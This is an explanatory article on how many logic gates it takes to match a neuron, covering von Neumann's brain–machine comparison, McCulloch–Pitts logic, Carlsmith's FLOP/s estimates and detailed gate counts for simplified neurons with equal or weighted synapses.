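# How Many Logic Gates Is a Neuron Worth? Comparing the Computing Power of Brains and Machines

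## Neurons, logic gates and von Neumann's first count

The neuron-to-gate ratio is the amount of digital logic needed to do the work of one neuron, the signalling cell of the nervous system. Brains consist of neurons and computers of logic gates, so any claim that a machine has the raw computing power of a human brain depends on a value for this ratio, whether or not the value is stated. The values differ enormously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gathered published estimates for the whole brain that range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second. One, for a simulation that tracks individual molecules, reaches 10⁴³.

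In *The Computer & the Brain*, an early attempt at the comparison, John von Neumann (1958) matched nerve cells one for one with vacuum tubes and transistors. This produced a definite number, but he then gave reasons to doubt the one-for-one ratio, which is the main difficulty with such comparisons. Following his argument requires some basic anatomy and electronics.

### The neuron

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its signals, and an axon, a long thin projection that carries signals away. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a certain level, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. The spike is, to a good approximation, all or nothing, so a stronger stimulus does not make it bigger.

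The far end of the axon splits into branches that meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, which pushes that cell's voltage towards its firing level (an excitatory synapse) or away from it (an inhibitory one). Neuroscientists often summarise the size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the two cells. Carlsmith points out that this basic account omits much, including chemicals that diffuse past many cells at once, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and any contribution from non-neuronal cells.

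The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used those four brains to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent (2025), who led the second group, nonetheless defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with computers, because 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of 1.6, while answers in this field differ by powers of ten.

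The brain's synapse count is less certain than its neuron count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains that whole-brain totals come from multiplying the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, both of which are uncertain. The article then halves the product because each synapse joins two cells. This is correct if the per-neuron figure includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but if it includes only incoming ones, halving makes the total too low by a factor of two. Most estimates lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron for 86 billion neurons. Individual cells can differ greatly from the average. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a figure of up to about 30,000 synapses for a single pyramidal neuron, the main cell type of the cerebral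 cortex.

### The gate

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. A logic gate is a small circuit of transistors that computes one elementary logical function. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. In today's standard technology, a two-input gate takes about four to six transistors, so treating a transistor count as a gate count overstates the number of gates by that factor.

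Most digital circuits work in step with a clock, a regular electrical signal, and the clock rate is the number of steps per second. Processors now run at a few billion steps per second. The clock rate doesn't show how much a circuit does in each step, so computing power is commonly measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on numbers written as a string of significant digits times a power of a fixed base, as in scientific notation. Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics processor that sold for around $10,000. Its clock rate is somewhat over a billion steps per second, so it does on the order of 100,000 operations in each step.

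A FLOP requires many gate operations. A calculation in von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* shows roughly how many. A ten-digit decimal number needs about thirty binary digits. Multiplying two such numbers means multiplying each binary digit of one by each binary digit of the other, which takes 30 × 30, or about a thousand, steps. The product of two binary digits is 1 only when both are 1, so each step is an AND operation. Adding the products takes more gates.

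### How the neuron became a logical element

The idea that a neuron and a gate are the same kind of thing has a definite origin. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, noticed that if a spike either happens or does not, then the statement "this neuron fires at time t" is simply true or false, and the rules of logic apply to it. They built their theory on five assumptions:

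1. Firing is all or none.
2. A neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window, and neither its past activity nor the position of those synapses changes that number.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
5. The connections of the network do not change.

Under these rules, a neuron fires at time t if, one synaptic delay earlier, enough of its excitatory inputs were active and none of its inhibitory inputs were. The simplest case, which von Neumann gave, is a neuron with two excitatory inputs. It is an AND gate if its threshold is two, because it fires only when both inputs fire together, and an OR gate if its threshold is one, because either input is then enough.

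McCulloch and Pitts proved a correspondence in both directions. For any network without loops, one can write down a logical expression that states exactly when each neuron fires, and for any expression of the permitted kind, one can construct a network that behaves accordingly. Their illustration is an odd fact about skin: a cold object that touches it for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays produces only cold. Let H(t) and C(t) mean that the heat receptor and the cold receptor fire at time t. The two sensations are then

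feels hot at t = H(t−1) OR [C(t−3) AND NOT C(t−2)]

feels cold at t = C(t−2) AND C(t−1)

and four neurons beyond the two receptors are enough to compute both.

This logic has a gap, and they knew it. A NOT gate must output a 1 when its input is 0, but a network in which every neuron waits for a stimulus cannot produce a spike without one. In an essay on the brain as a computing machine, McCulloch described such neurons as giving only half the calculus, and added that the brain makes up the other half because it always has some background activity for inhibition to suppress. An electronic gate avoids this problem because its power supply provides a constant 1.

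The more serious limitation for counting hardware is that the theorems establish which networks can exist, but not how large they must be. Real neurons constantly break the second assumption by tiring after they fire, and the fifth by learning. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this by substituting a fictitious network of unchanging neurons that behaves the same way, though they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

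The substitute can require many extra neurons. To imitate a neuron whose threshold stays raised for M synaptic delays after each spike, McCulloch and Pitts attach loops of 1, 2, 3 and up to M neurons. If M is ten, that takes 55 extra neurons to reproduce the raised threshold of one. A single chain of ten, with a connection taken from each neuron, would work as well, so a count of this sort depends heavily on how cleverly the circuit is designed. Von Neumann thought the 1943 result was the most significant this approach had yet produced. He took it to mean that some finite network can perform any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously, but he treated whether that network would fit inside a skull as a separate problem.

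### One neuron against one tube

In his 1958 book, von Neumann treated neurons, vacuum tubes and transistors as versions of the same component, which he called an active organ. It receives pulses and, under the right conditions, emits one. This amounts to counting a neuron as about one logic gate. He then compared neurons with tubes and transistors on speed, size and power.

For speed, von Neumann used the time a component needs before it can act again normally. A neuron passes on a signal within a few ten-thousandths of a second but then needs about 1.5 × 10⁻² seconds to recover, and he judged the longer time more relevant. For size, he divided a brain volume of about a litre by 10¹⁰ neurons, the estimate at the time, and compared the result with the space a component took up in a well-packed machine. For power, he divided the brain's 10 watts by the same number of neurons.

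| | One neuron | One tube or transistor, 1950s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before it can act again | about 10⁻² s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | machine, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power | 10⁻⁹ W | 0.1 W (transistor), 5 to 10 W (tube) | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

For vacuum tubes alone, the brain's advantage in power is nearer 10¹⁰, but von Neumann kept the lower range. Dividing the brain's advantage in size or power by the machine's advantage in speed shows that, for the same volume or power, the brain can perform about 10⁴ times as many actions as the machine in the same time.

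A litre of brain holds 10¹⁰ neurons. With the recovery time von Neumann gave, each can act at most 67 times a second, so together they can perform about 7 × 10¹¹ actions per second. A litre of 1950s electronics holds between 10 and 100 components, each acting a million to ten million times a second, for a total of between 10⁷ and 10⁹. The brain's total is about 7,000 times 10⁸, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. This comparison assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate, but real neurons fire far less often.

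The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The volume and power comparisons both divide by the same count of neurons, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Using 86 billion neurons instead of 10 billion, with everything else unchanged, multiplies both advantages by 8.6 and raises the net figure from 10⁴ to nearly 10⁵. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann had arrived at a factor of a million. He estimated that a tube took up a billion times as much space and used a billion times as much power as a neuron, but was only about 2,000 times as fast, after a discount for the time tubes in a computer sit idle. By the time of the book, he had included faster components and the smaller, lower-power transistor, dropped the discount for idleness, and tripled his figure for the neuron's recovery time. The first change reflects progress in engineering, while the other two were his own choices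 about how to do the calculation.

He also warned against reading the single figure too literally. It assumes that one fast component can replace many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn. Often it can, but the machine then needs more memory, because it must store intermediate results that the brain, working in parallel, doesn't have to store. Conversely, some calculations need the result of one step before the next can start, and adding neurons doesn't make those faster. The figure of 10⁴ is long out of date, since a chip now carries billions of transistors, but forecasters still use the same method. They decide what counts as one component, count the components and multiply by speed.

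### Counting synapses instead

Von Neumann acknowledged a few pages later that the weak point is the first step, the choice of component. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold is a logic gate, but few neurons have only two inputs. McCulloch wrote that whether a large neuron fires depends on special combinations among as many as a thousand incoming terminals. The positions of the active synapses on the cell and relative to one another may also matter. Pulses that arrive at slightly different times may partly add up, and a cell behaves differently for a while after it fires.

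Von Neumann argued that if a neuron responds to some combinations of synapses and ignores others, it is more than one basic organ, and the sensible thing to count is presumably synapses. He expected this to raise the count by a factor of 10 to 100, which would increase his net advantage for the brain from 10⁴ to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Neurons are now thought to have 1,200 to 12,000 synapses each, so counting synapses instead of neurons raises the count by a factor of 1,200 to 12,000, which is more than he expected.

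In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann had already defended counting a neuron as one switch. He granted critics of the digital picture that a neuron is a complicated continuous device underneath, but so is a vacuum tube, which behaves like a switch only under suitable operating conditions. Engineers count the tube as one switch because that is how it normally works in the machine, and he argued that the neuron deserves the same treatment. This is a good answer to the objection that spikes are not truly all or none. It is much weaker against the argument from synapses, because a cell's output can be perfectly binary and still depend on thousands of inputs in a complicated way, and a circuit that reproduces that dependence needs many gates.

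Von Neumann also did not claim to know whether the complications have a useful function. He thought it quite conceivable that they have none, in which case the neuron count would still be the right measure. He thought it equally possible that some of them make the nervous system partly analog, and then even a count of synapses would be hard to interpret. A human brain has about 10¹¹ basic elements if neurons are the right unit, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ if synapses are. Choosing between these totals means deciding which features of a neuron a machine has to reproduce (the number of its inputs, their separate weights, their places on the dendrites, their timing), and counting cells more accurately does not help with that.

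## Deciding what "equivalent" requires

Estimating the neuron-to-gate ratio requires first deciding what the gates must reproduce. The strictest standard, neuron imitation, requires a circuit for each neuron that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. A looser standard, brain-like performance, requires the machine to do the brain's tasks by a method that resembles the brain's but need not match it cell by cell. The loosest, task performance, lets the machine do those tasks by any method.

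The gate count for multiplication depends heavily on which standard is used. Von Neumann's thousand or so AND operations for two ten-digit numbers become roughly 5,000 gates in a standard circuit that also adds up the partial results, so 5,000 gates are enough under task performance. A person who multiplies on paper uses vision, memory and control of the hand, and neuron imitation requires gates for every cell involved. One such cell can need more gates than the whole multiplier. A circuit of two-input gates needs at least n − 1 gates for its output to depend on n inputs, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses needs about 10,000 gates, before any are added for synaptic weights or timing.

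Arithmetic is an extreme case, because people are bad at it. For a task such as recognising a face, nobody knows how much less computation the best possible method would use than the brain does.

### Four meanings of "the FLOP/s of the brain"

People who quote a FLOP/s figure for the brain seldom explain what they mean by it. Carlsmith sorted the possible meanings into four groups:

1. The FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks, by any method.
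2. The FLOP/s needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's.
3. The FLOP/s needed to perform them with a system that some stated process, such as human engineering or a certain kind of training, could actually find.
4. The FLOP/s suggested by some other analogy with computers, such as the number of operations the brain "performs" each second.

A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and returning working code within an hour. The comparison therefore excludes consciousness, unless consciousness is itself such a relation.

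The second meaning is hard to apply because resemblance comes in degrees. A program might divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but work nothing like a brain within each half. Carlsmith shows that the difficulty remains even for a machine that engineers fully understand, using the example of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that can run the video game Donkey Kong. Playing the game "the way the 6502 does" might mean copying every transistor, every gate, every adder or only the overall layout, and each reading requires a different amount of computing power. We would face the same choice even if we understood the brain completely. Under one proposed rule, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, an algorithm qualifies only if all its states correspond to brain states and its steps mirror the brain's steps. He thinks something like this might work, but an estimator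 would still have to decide how exact the correspondence must be.

One way to test a standard is to apply it to a computer whose capacity is already known. For the V100 graphics processor, a good standard should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But the chip has about 21 billion transistors, and simulating each one with a single FLOP per clock step would take more than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity. Requiring a machine to imitate neurons may inflate the estimate for the brain in the same way, though nobody can say by how much.

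For forecasting, Carlsmith prefers a version of the third meaning, the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use. It bears most directly on when such systems will arrive, but estimating it requires predicting the course of research as well as the properties of brains. The fourth meaning is mostly misleading. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it transmits spikes across synapses, and "operations per second" could refer to either, so an estimator has to justify the choice of what to count. One variant does pass the V100 check. It is the fewest FLOP/s that could perform every task that a programmer of unlimited skill could program the brain to do. But it is unclear what counts as programming a brain. Teaching it presumably does, and rewiring it into a different device presumably doesn't, but many possible changes fall between the two.

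### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge across the river is made of steel. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes little sense, but the builder can work out how many bricks would do the job of each piece of steel. If the total came to 100,000, that many bricks would be enough to build a bridge, though a design not copied from the steel one might need fewer.

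Estimates that start from the brain have the same form. If a circuit with a given number of gates reproduces everything in the brain that matters to its tasks, that many gates are enough, but the minimum may be lower by an unknown amount. A parity date based on that number is a date by which the hardware is adequate, assuming the right software, though adequate hardware may have existed years earlier.

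The gap between sufficient and necessary computing power would be small if evolution had already found nearly the best methods. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency, and that these tasks take up most of its resources. Carlsmith reports the suggestion without investigating it. His probabilities for FLOP/s figures apply to a narrower target, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role of its counterpart in the brain. He admits this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

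### Imitation is expensive in both directions

Even if it takes 10,000 gates to imitate a neuron, that doesn't necessarily mean one neuron could replace 10,000 gates. Experiments that built gates out of living neurons show why.

In *An experimental evidence-based computational paradigm for new logic-gates in neuronal activity* (2013), Vardi, Guberman and colleagues grew cortical neurons from newborn rats for two to three weeks on a plate with 60 electrodes. Each culture held about 1.3 million cells. The experimenters blocked the synapses with drugs, so the neurons could no longer drive one another, and supplied the connections themselves. When one electrode picked up a spike, the equipment stimulated the next neuron in the circuit after a set delay.

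Their AND gate used five neurons, two of which, A and B, were the inputs. B connected directly to the output neuron, E, while A connected to it through two intermediate neurons. A single pulse was too weak to make E fire, but two pulses within about half a millisecond of each other usually made it fire. (When two pulses came within a tenth of a millisecond of each other, the equipment could not deliver them separately, so the team gave one longer pulse instead.) At first, the signal from A arrived about 1.6 milliseconds before the signal from B, so E did not fire even when both inputs were active.

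The circuit then changed by itself. A neuron that fires repeatedly takes slightly longer to respond each time, so a route with three neurons slows down faster than a route with one. A longer follow-up, *A computational paradigm for dynamic logic-gates in neuronal activity* (Goldental, Guberman and colleagues, 2014), models the delay as growing by a constant amount per spike. If that amount is 5 microseconds, the route from A gains 15 microseconds per round and the route from B gains 5, so the gap closes by 10. After 110 rounds it has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.5 milliseconds, and E begins to fire when both inputs do. After another 100 rounds, or ten seconds at ten rounds per second, the gap has reached half a millisecond in the other direction, and E stops firing. In the experiment, the circuit went from no response to AND and back to no response. A few minutes' rest restores the original delays.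 The team also built OR, NOT and XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). For XOR, they showed the change of function by resetting the delays between runs, because a change without intervention would have required much longer chains.

Goldental and colleagues used five neurons for their AND gate, but they note that an unchanging gate would typically need only three, two for input and one for output. The two intermediate neurons were there to make the timing drift. By McCulloch and Pitts's way of counting, the output neuron alone is the gate. None of these counts includes the equipment that detected spikes and timed the pulses, although it did some of the work.

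Even so, the experiment shows what goes wrong if an estimator inverts the ratio. At five neurons per gate, 86 billion neurons could make about 17 billion gates. At 10,000 gates per neuron, imitating those neurons would take 860 trillion gates. The totals differ by a factor of 50,000 because each kind of component leaves much of its capacity unused when it imitates the other. A forecast about computers needs to count the gates required to imitate neurons.

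A circuit that has to imitate neurons must reproduce the drift. In the simplest model, this takes a counter for each cell and a rule for recovery. If the circuit only has to match the brain's task performance, it can ignore the drift unless the brain uses it. Goldental and colleagues showed in theory how gates that drift this way could detect edges in an image, but left open whether the drift is useful in a living brain or just a side effect, like noise.

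### The objection that brains are not digital

A broader objection is that brains do not compute with gates at all. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that a digital code needs a finite set of digit types and a definite position for each digit in a string, and that spike trains have neither. It says that the frequency and timing of spikes matter, which vary by degree, and that neurons are too noisy and too loosely synchronised to give each spike a position. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023), which is about programming hardware modelled on nervous systems, contrasts the brain, which behaves reliably with unreliable parts, with digital machines, which replace physical time with the steps of a shared clock and get their reliability from switches that settle firmly into one of two states.

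These are good reasons to doubt that a neuron is literally a logic gate, but weaker reasons to reject the estimates. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) argues that analog computation is still computation, and that people mistake features of digital machines for features of all computing. This may settle whether to call the brain a computer, but it doesn't help estimate its computing power. Carlsmith's answer is more useful here. His estimates require only that some number of FLOP/s be enough for the brain's tasks, not that the brain perform anything like a FLOP, just as a brick bridge can do the job of a bridge that contains no bricks.

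Carlsmith adopts that remaining assumption without defending it, and it can be challenged. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites a result by Pour-El and Richards that some differential equations have solutions that an analog device could compute but no discrete system can. If the brain's abilities depended on such an equation, no number of gates would be enough. But the result concerns exact solutions, and noise makes it doubtful that a brain could exploit them. If noise blurs a voltage by one per cent of its range, only about 100 values can be told apart, and seven binary digits can record which one occurred.

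A more serious problem is that a computable process can still take a great deal of computation. Carlsmith concedes that continuous timing or complex chemistry might be easy for the brain but take many FLOP/s to simulate, which is one reason he leaves some probability on very high figures. For example, neurons have no natural clock for a simulation to copy, so the programmer has to choose a time step, and steps of a tenth of a millisecond take ten times as much computation as steps of one millisecond. The longer step would be too coarse for the rat-neuron AND gate, which depends on differences of half a millisecond, unless the program also stored exact spike times. An estimate based on task performance can leave out any of these details that the tasks don't need, but one based on neuron imitation has to count all of them.

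### Who has to prove what

Experts who agree on a standard can still disagree about how much biology it takes to meet it. Carlsmith concluded from his interviews that much depends on where they place the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for a strong reason to add anything. He gives the neuroscientist Markus Meister as an example. Others start with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and ask for proof that a simplification keeps everything that matters. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate a nematode worm, told him that while the question is open, the default should be the highest estimate of the computation needed.

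Larson's own field gives his position some support. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the animal in a wide range of situations. This evidence is limited because the map does not include the synaptic weights, so a simple model could fail for lack of data. The success of simple models may also deserve less weight, because researchers may neglect detailed models that take a lot of computation to run and are hard to fit to measurements, whether or not those models are closer to the truth.

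But as von Neumann pointed out about the vacuum tube, physical detail alone is not evidence of function. Requiring a model to keep all of a transistor's analog behaviour would overestimate the V100's computing power by even more than the factor of 200,000 above. Proving a simplified neuron equivalent to a real one is also very hard. Experimenters cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and they don't know what most brain circuits are for, so they cannot test whether a simplified version still does the job. Without this knowledge, estimates stay high if they start from biological detail and low if they start from a simple model.

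Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to forecast what it will find. A cautious scientist can reasonably refuse to discard a mechanism until someone shows that it is dispensable, but a forecaster has to assign a probability to its being needed. A larger estimate of the computation required is not the best guess just because nobody can rule it out. The conservative figure suits someone who must be nearly certain of having enough hardware, but as a central forecast it would put the parity date too late if simpler models turn out to be adequate. Carlsmith spread his own probabilities over a wide range and warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

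## Counting the gates for one simplified neuron

A threshold neuron, as McCulloch and Pitts defined it, fires when enough of its inputs are active, so a circuit that imitates it only has to count the active inputs and compare the total with a fixed threshold. The calculations below use a neuron with 1,000 synapses, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of the human average.

### Equal weights

Suppose every synapse has the same weight. The circuit then has to add up 1,000 binary digits, or bits, one for each synapse, which is 1 if a spike has just arrived there and 0 if not. The standard component for this is the full adder, which takes three bits and outputs their sum as a two-digit binary number. It needs five two-input gates. Two XOR gates produce the right-hand digit, and two AND gates and an OR gate produce the left-hand digit, called the carry.

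Four full adders, or 20 gates, can count the active inputs of a neuron with seven inputs. The first adder takes three of the inputs. The second takes the units digit of that result and two more inputs, and the third takes the second's units digit and the last two inputs. This leaves one units digit and three carries. The fourth adder combines the carries into a twos digit and a fours digit, which completes the three-digit binary count. If the neuron fires when at least four inputs are active, the comparison needs no extra gates, because the fours digit is 1 exactly when the count is four or more.

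Each full adder replaces three bits with two, removing one bit. A count that can reach 1,000 has ten binary digits, so reducing 1,000 bits to ten takes 990 full adders, at five gates each. Four columns have two bits left over, and each needs a half adder of two gates to combine them. The total is 4,958 gates. Comparing the count with a threshold adds a few dozen at most, so the neuron takes about 5,000 gates, or five per synapse.

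A better design can use about a tenth fewer gates. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) shows that adding n bits to get an m-digit total takes at most 4.5n − 2m gates, compared with at most 5n − 3m for the older method. For 1,000 inputs, the limits are 4,480 and 4,970. The new design passes on some pairs of bits as one of the bits and the XOR of both, which lets eight gates do the work of two full adders.

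Nobody knows the smallest possible circuit, but theorists have bounded its size for the majority function, which outputs 1 if at least half its inputs are 1. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum for n inputs lies between about 2.5n and 4.5n gates, so 5,000 gates is at most about twice what is necessary for a threshold at half the inputs. Some thresholds need fewer gates. For example, a neuron that fires on any single input is one large OR, which takes 999 gates.

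Once the circuit has counted the active synapses, a more complicated firing rule adds few gates. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021) cites a classic result that any logical function of n bits needs at most on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. For a ten-bit count that is about 100, so a neuron that fired only for certain totals, chosen arbitrarily, would still take about 5,000. If the output instead depends in an arbitrary way on which synapses are active, the formula applies to all 1,000 inputs and gives about 10²⁹⁸ gates.

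These small circuits pass signals through many gates in turn. A circuit with only a few layers has to be far larger, even if each gate can have any number of inputs. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) showed that the smallest circuit with n inputs and d layers grows as 2 to the power of n^(1/(d−1)), apart from a constant factor in the exponent. With three layers and 1,000 inputs, the exponent is about 32 if that constant is 1, which means billions of gates. A circuit imitating a neuron doesn't need the speed that so few layers would give. For 320 inputs, Goncharov and colleagues give a circuit of 2,529 gates in which no signal passes through more than 30. Thirty gates in a row take on the order of a nanosecond, while a neuron works in milliseconds.

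### Adjustable weights

A better imitation gives each synapse its own adjustable weight, say an eight-digit binary number from 0 to 255. The circuit must add the weight only if a spike has arrived, so it combines each digit of the weight with the input bit in an AND gate. This takes eight gates per synapse, or 8,000 for all 1,000 synapses.

The circuit then has 8,000 bits to add, in eight columns of 1,000. Full adders work as before, except that each carry moves to the next column. The largest possible total, 255,000, has 18 binary digits, so reducing the 8,000 bits to 18 takes just under 8,000 full adders, or about 40,000 gates. The masking gates bring the count to about 48,000, and the comparison and an allowance for control bring it to roughly 50,000. Inhibitory synapses barely change the count, since the circuit can total them separately and subtract.

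A neuron takes roughly six gates for every bit of weight, one to mask the bit and five to add it, so the total depends on how many bits the weights need. Some threshold functions of n inputs need weights with on the order of n log n bits each, and none needs more, as *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* (2022) explains. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) traces the upper limit to 1961 and the proof that some functions reach it to the 1990s. For 1,000 inputs, n log n is about 10,000, so a neuron with weights that long would take about 60 million gates.

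This worst case is a poor guide to real neurons. It requires the right output for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input patterns, but a neuron receives almost none of them in its lifetime, and biological noise would swamp such fine distinctions. A network can also avoid long weights by using more neurons. *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* (2017) cites a proof that adding one layer of threshold neurons lets a network use moderate weights instead of very large ones, while its size grows only polynomially.

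### How precise synapses are

The best-known measurement comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They examined electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and found places where one axon forms two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses share the same history of activity on both sides, so if learning set their strengths exactly, the strengths should be equal. They compared the sizes of the spines, the small knobs on a dendrite that carry synapses, because size correlates closely with strength. The pairs matched well enough to imply at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. This is a minimum because errors in measuring the spines also make pairs look less alike.

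Later work gives lower figures. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates the information in a spine's volume and surface area at 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states, across several mammalian brains. Its estimate for the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, compared with earlier values of 2.7 to 4.7. It attributes the difference to the method of calculation. Both approaches infer synaptic strength from anatomy, so neither directly measures how finely a synapse's effect on the receiving cell can vary.

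At six gates per bit, weights of two to five bits would bring the neuron down to between 12,000 and 30,000 gates. But an adder may need more binary digits to represent a synapse's strength than the synapse stores in bits of information. If each of 26 strengths were 18 per cent greater than the one before, the strongest would be about 60 times the weakest. An ordinary binary number would then need nine digits to reach the strongest in steps small enough to separate the two weakest. Eight-bit weights are therefore a reasonable choice for imitating a neuron, even though a synapse seems to store fewer than eight bits.

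Lower precision may be enough for task performance. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, a theoretical study of synapses with up to about eight states, found that the number of states hardly affects the information stored per synapse when synapses are few, though extra states help when there are many. Artificial networks can also work well with coarse weights. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) reported that cutting the weights of the language model Llama-3-8B from eight bits to four lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 68.2 to 67.5 per cent. Across the disputed range of precision, the gate count changes by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the effect of speed.

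### One circuit for a million neurons

A circuit that finishes a neuron's update in a nanosecond and then waits a millisecond for the next one is idle almost all the time. An engineer would use it to update other neurons in the meantime.

The usual technique is pipelining. Registers, which hold bits from one clock step to the next, divide the adder into stages, so one neuron's inputs can enter the first stage as soon as the previous neuron's move to the second. Each answer still takes several steps, but the circuit produces a new one at every step. If a step takes a nanosecond and each neuron needs an update every millisecond, one circuit can handle a million neurons. The hardware ratio, the number of gates built per neuron, then falls from 5,000 to 0.005. The registers and a faster adder might double that to 0.01, which is still tiny compared with 5,000.

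Sharing a circuit among neurons doesn't change the throughput ratio, which is the number of gate operations per second needed per neuron. Each update still takes 5,000 operations, so 1,000 updates a second require 5 million gate operations per second.

| For each neuron with 1,000 synapses | Own circuit | Circuit shared by a million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, equal weights | 5,000 | 0.005 |
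| Gates, 8-bit weights | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Gate operations per second, equal weights | 5 million | 5 million |
| Gate operations per second, 8-bit weights | 50 million | 50 million |
| Bits of weight to store, 8-bit weights | 8,000 | 8,000 |

A different design can also lower the throughput ratio. Most inputs are 0 in any given millisecond, so a circuit could act only when a spike arrives at a synapse (a synaptic event). It would add one 8-bit weight to an 18-digit running total, which takes at most about 90 gate operations. If every input fires once a second, 1,000 synapses need 90,000 gate operations per second instead of 50 million.

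### What sharing does not save

Neurons can take turns using an adder, but each needs its own weights. These take up 8,000 bits per neuron, as the table's last row shows, and must stay in memory between updates. Static memory, the fast kind on the processor, normally uses six transistors per bit, so one neuron's weights take 48,000 transistors, equivalent to about 7,000 gates. The neuron's share of the adder is a twentieth of a gate. Denser memory on separate chips uses about one transistor per bit, which is still about 8,000 transistors per neuron.

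Sharing a circuit also means storing which neuron connects to which, information that the wires hold when every neuron has its own circuit. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes five bytes (a byte is eight bits), so the addresses for 1,000 synapses take 5,000 bytes, five times as much as the weights. The neuron with equal weights needs these addresses too, although it has no weights to store.

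A shared circuit that updates one neuron per nanosecond must also fetch that neuron's 1,000 bytes of weights from memory in the same nanosecond, which takes a bandwidth of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes) per second. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for Rubin, its 2026 processor for AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 22. That is enough for about 20 such circuits, which can handle 20 million neurons. Together the circuits contain a million gates, a negligible fraction of the chip.

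Rubin can do so much arithmetic relative to its bandwidth because AI programs reuse the data they fetch. The chip can perform about 900 8-bit operations for every byte it reads, and a language model can use them by applying the same weight to many pieces of text at once. In a simulated brain, each weight belongs to a single synapse and is used for only one multiplication and one addition per update, so most of the arithmetic units would be idle.

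Fetching weights only when spikes arrive reduces the bandwidth needed, so storage becomes the limit. Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights of 288 million such neurons, or both the weights and addresses of 48 million.

### From gates to FLOP

Published estimates for the brain are mostly in FLOP/s, so the gate counts need converting. The basic step in neural-network hardware is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chip makers count it as two operations.

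Biswas and Jin (2025), in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier*, laid out an 8-bit multiplier with 439 gates and 2,940 transistors. That is 6.7 transistors per gate, a little above the usual four to six because adders contain many XOR gates, which need more transistors. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* reports 487 gates for an 8-bit multiplier generated by software and 119 for a 4-bit one. Restricting 8-bit weights to powers of two replaces multiplication with shifting and reduces the gate count from 487 to 180.

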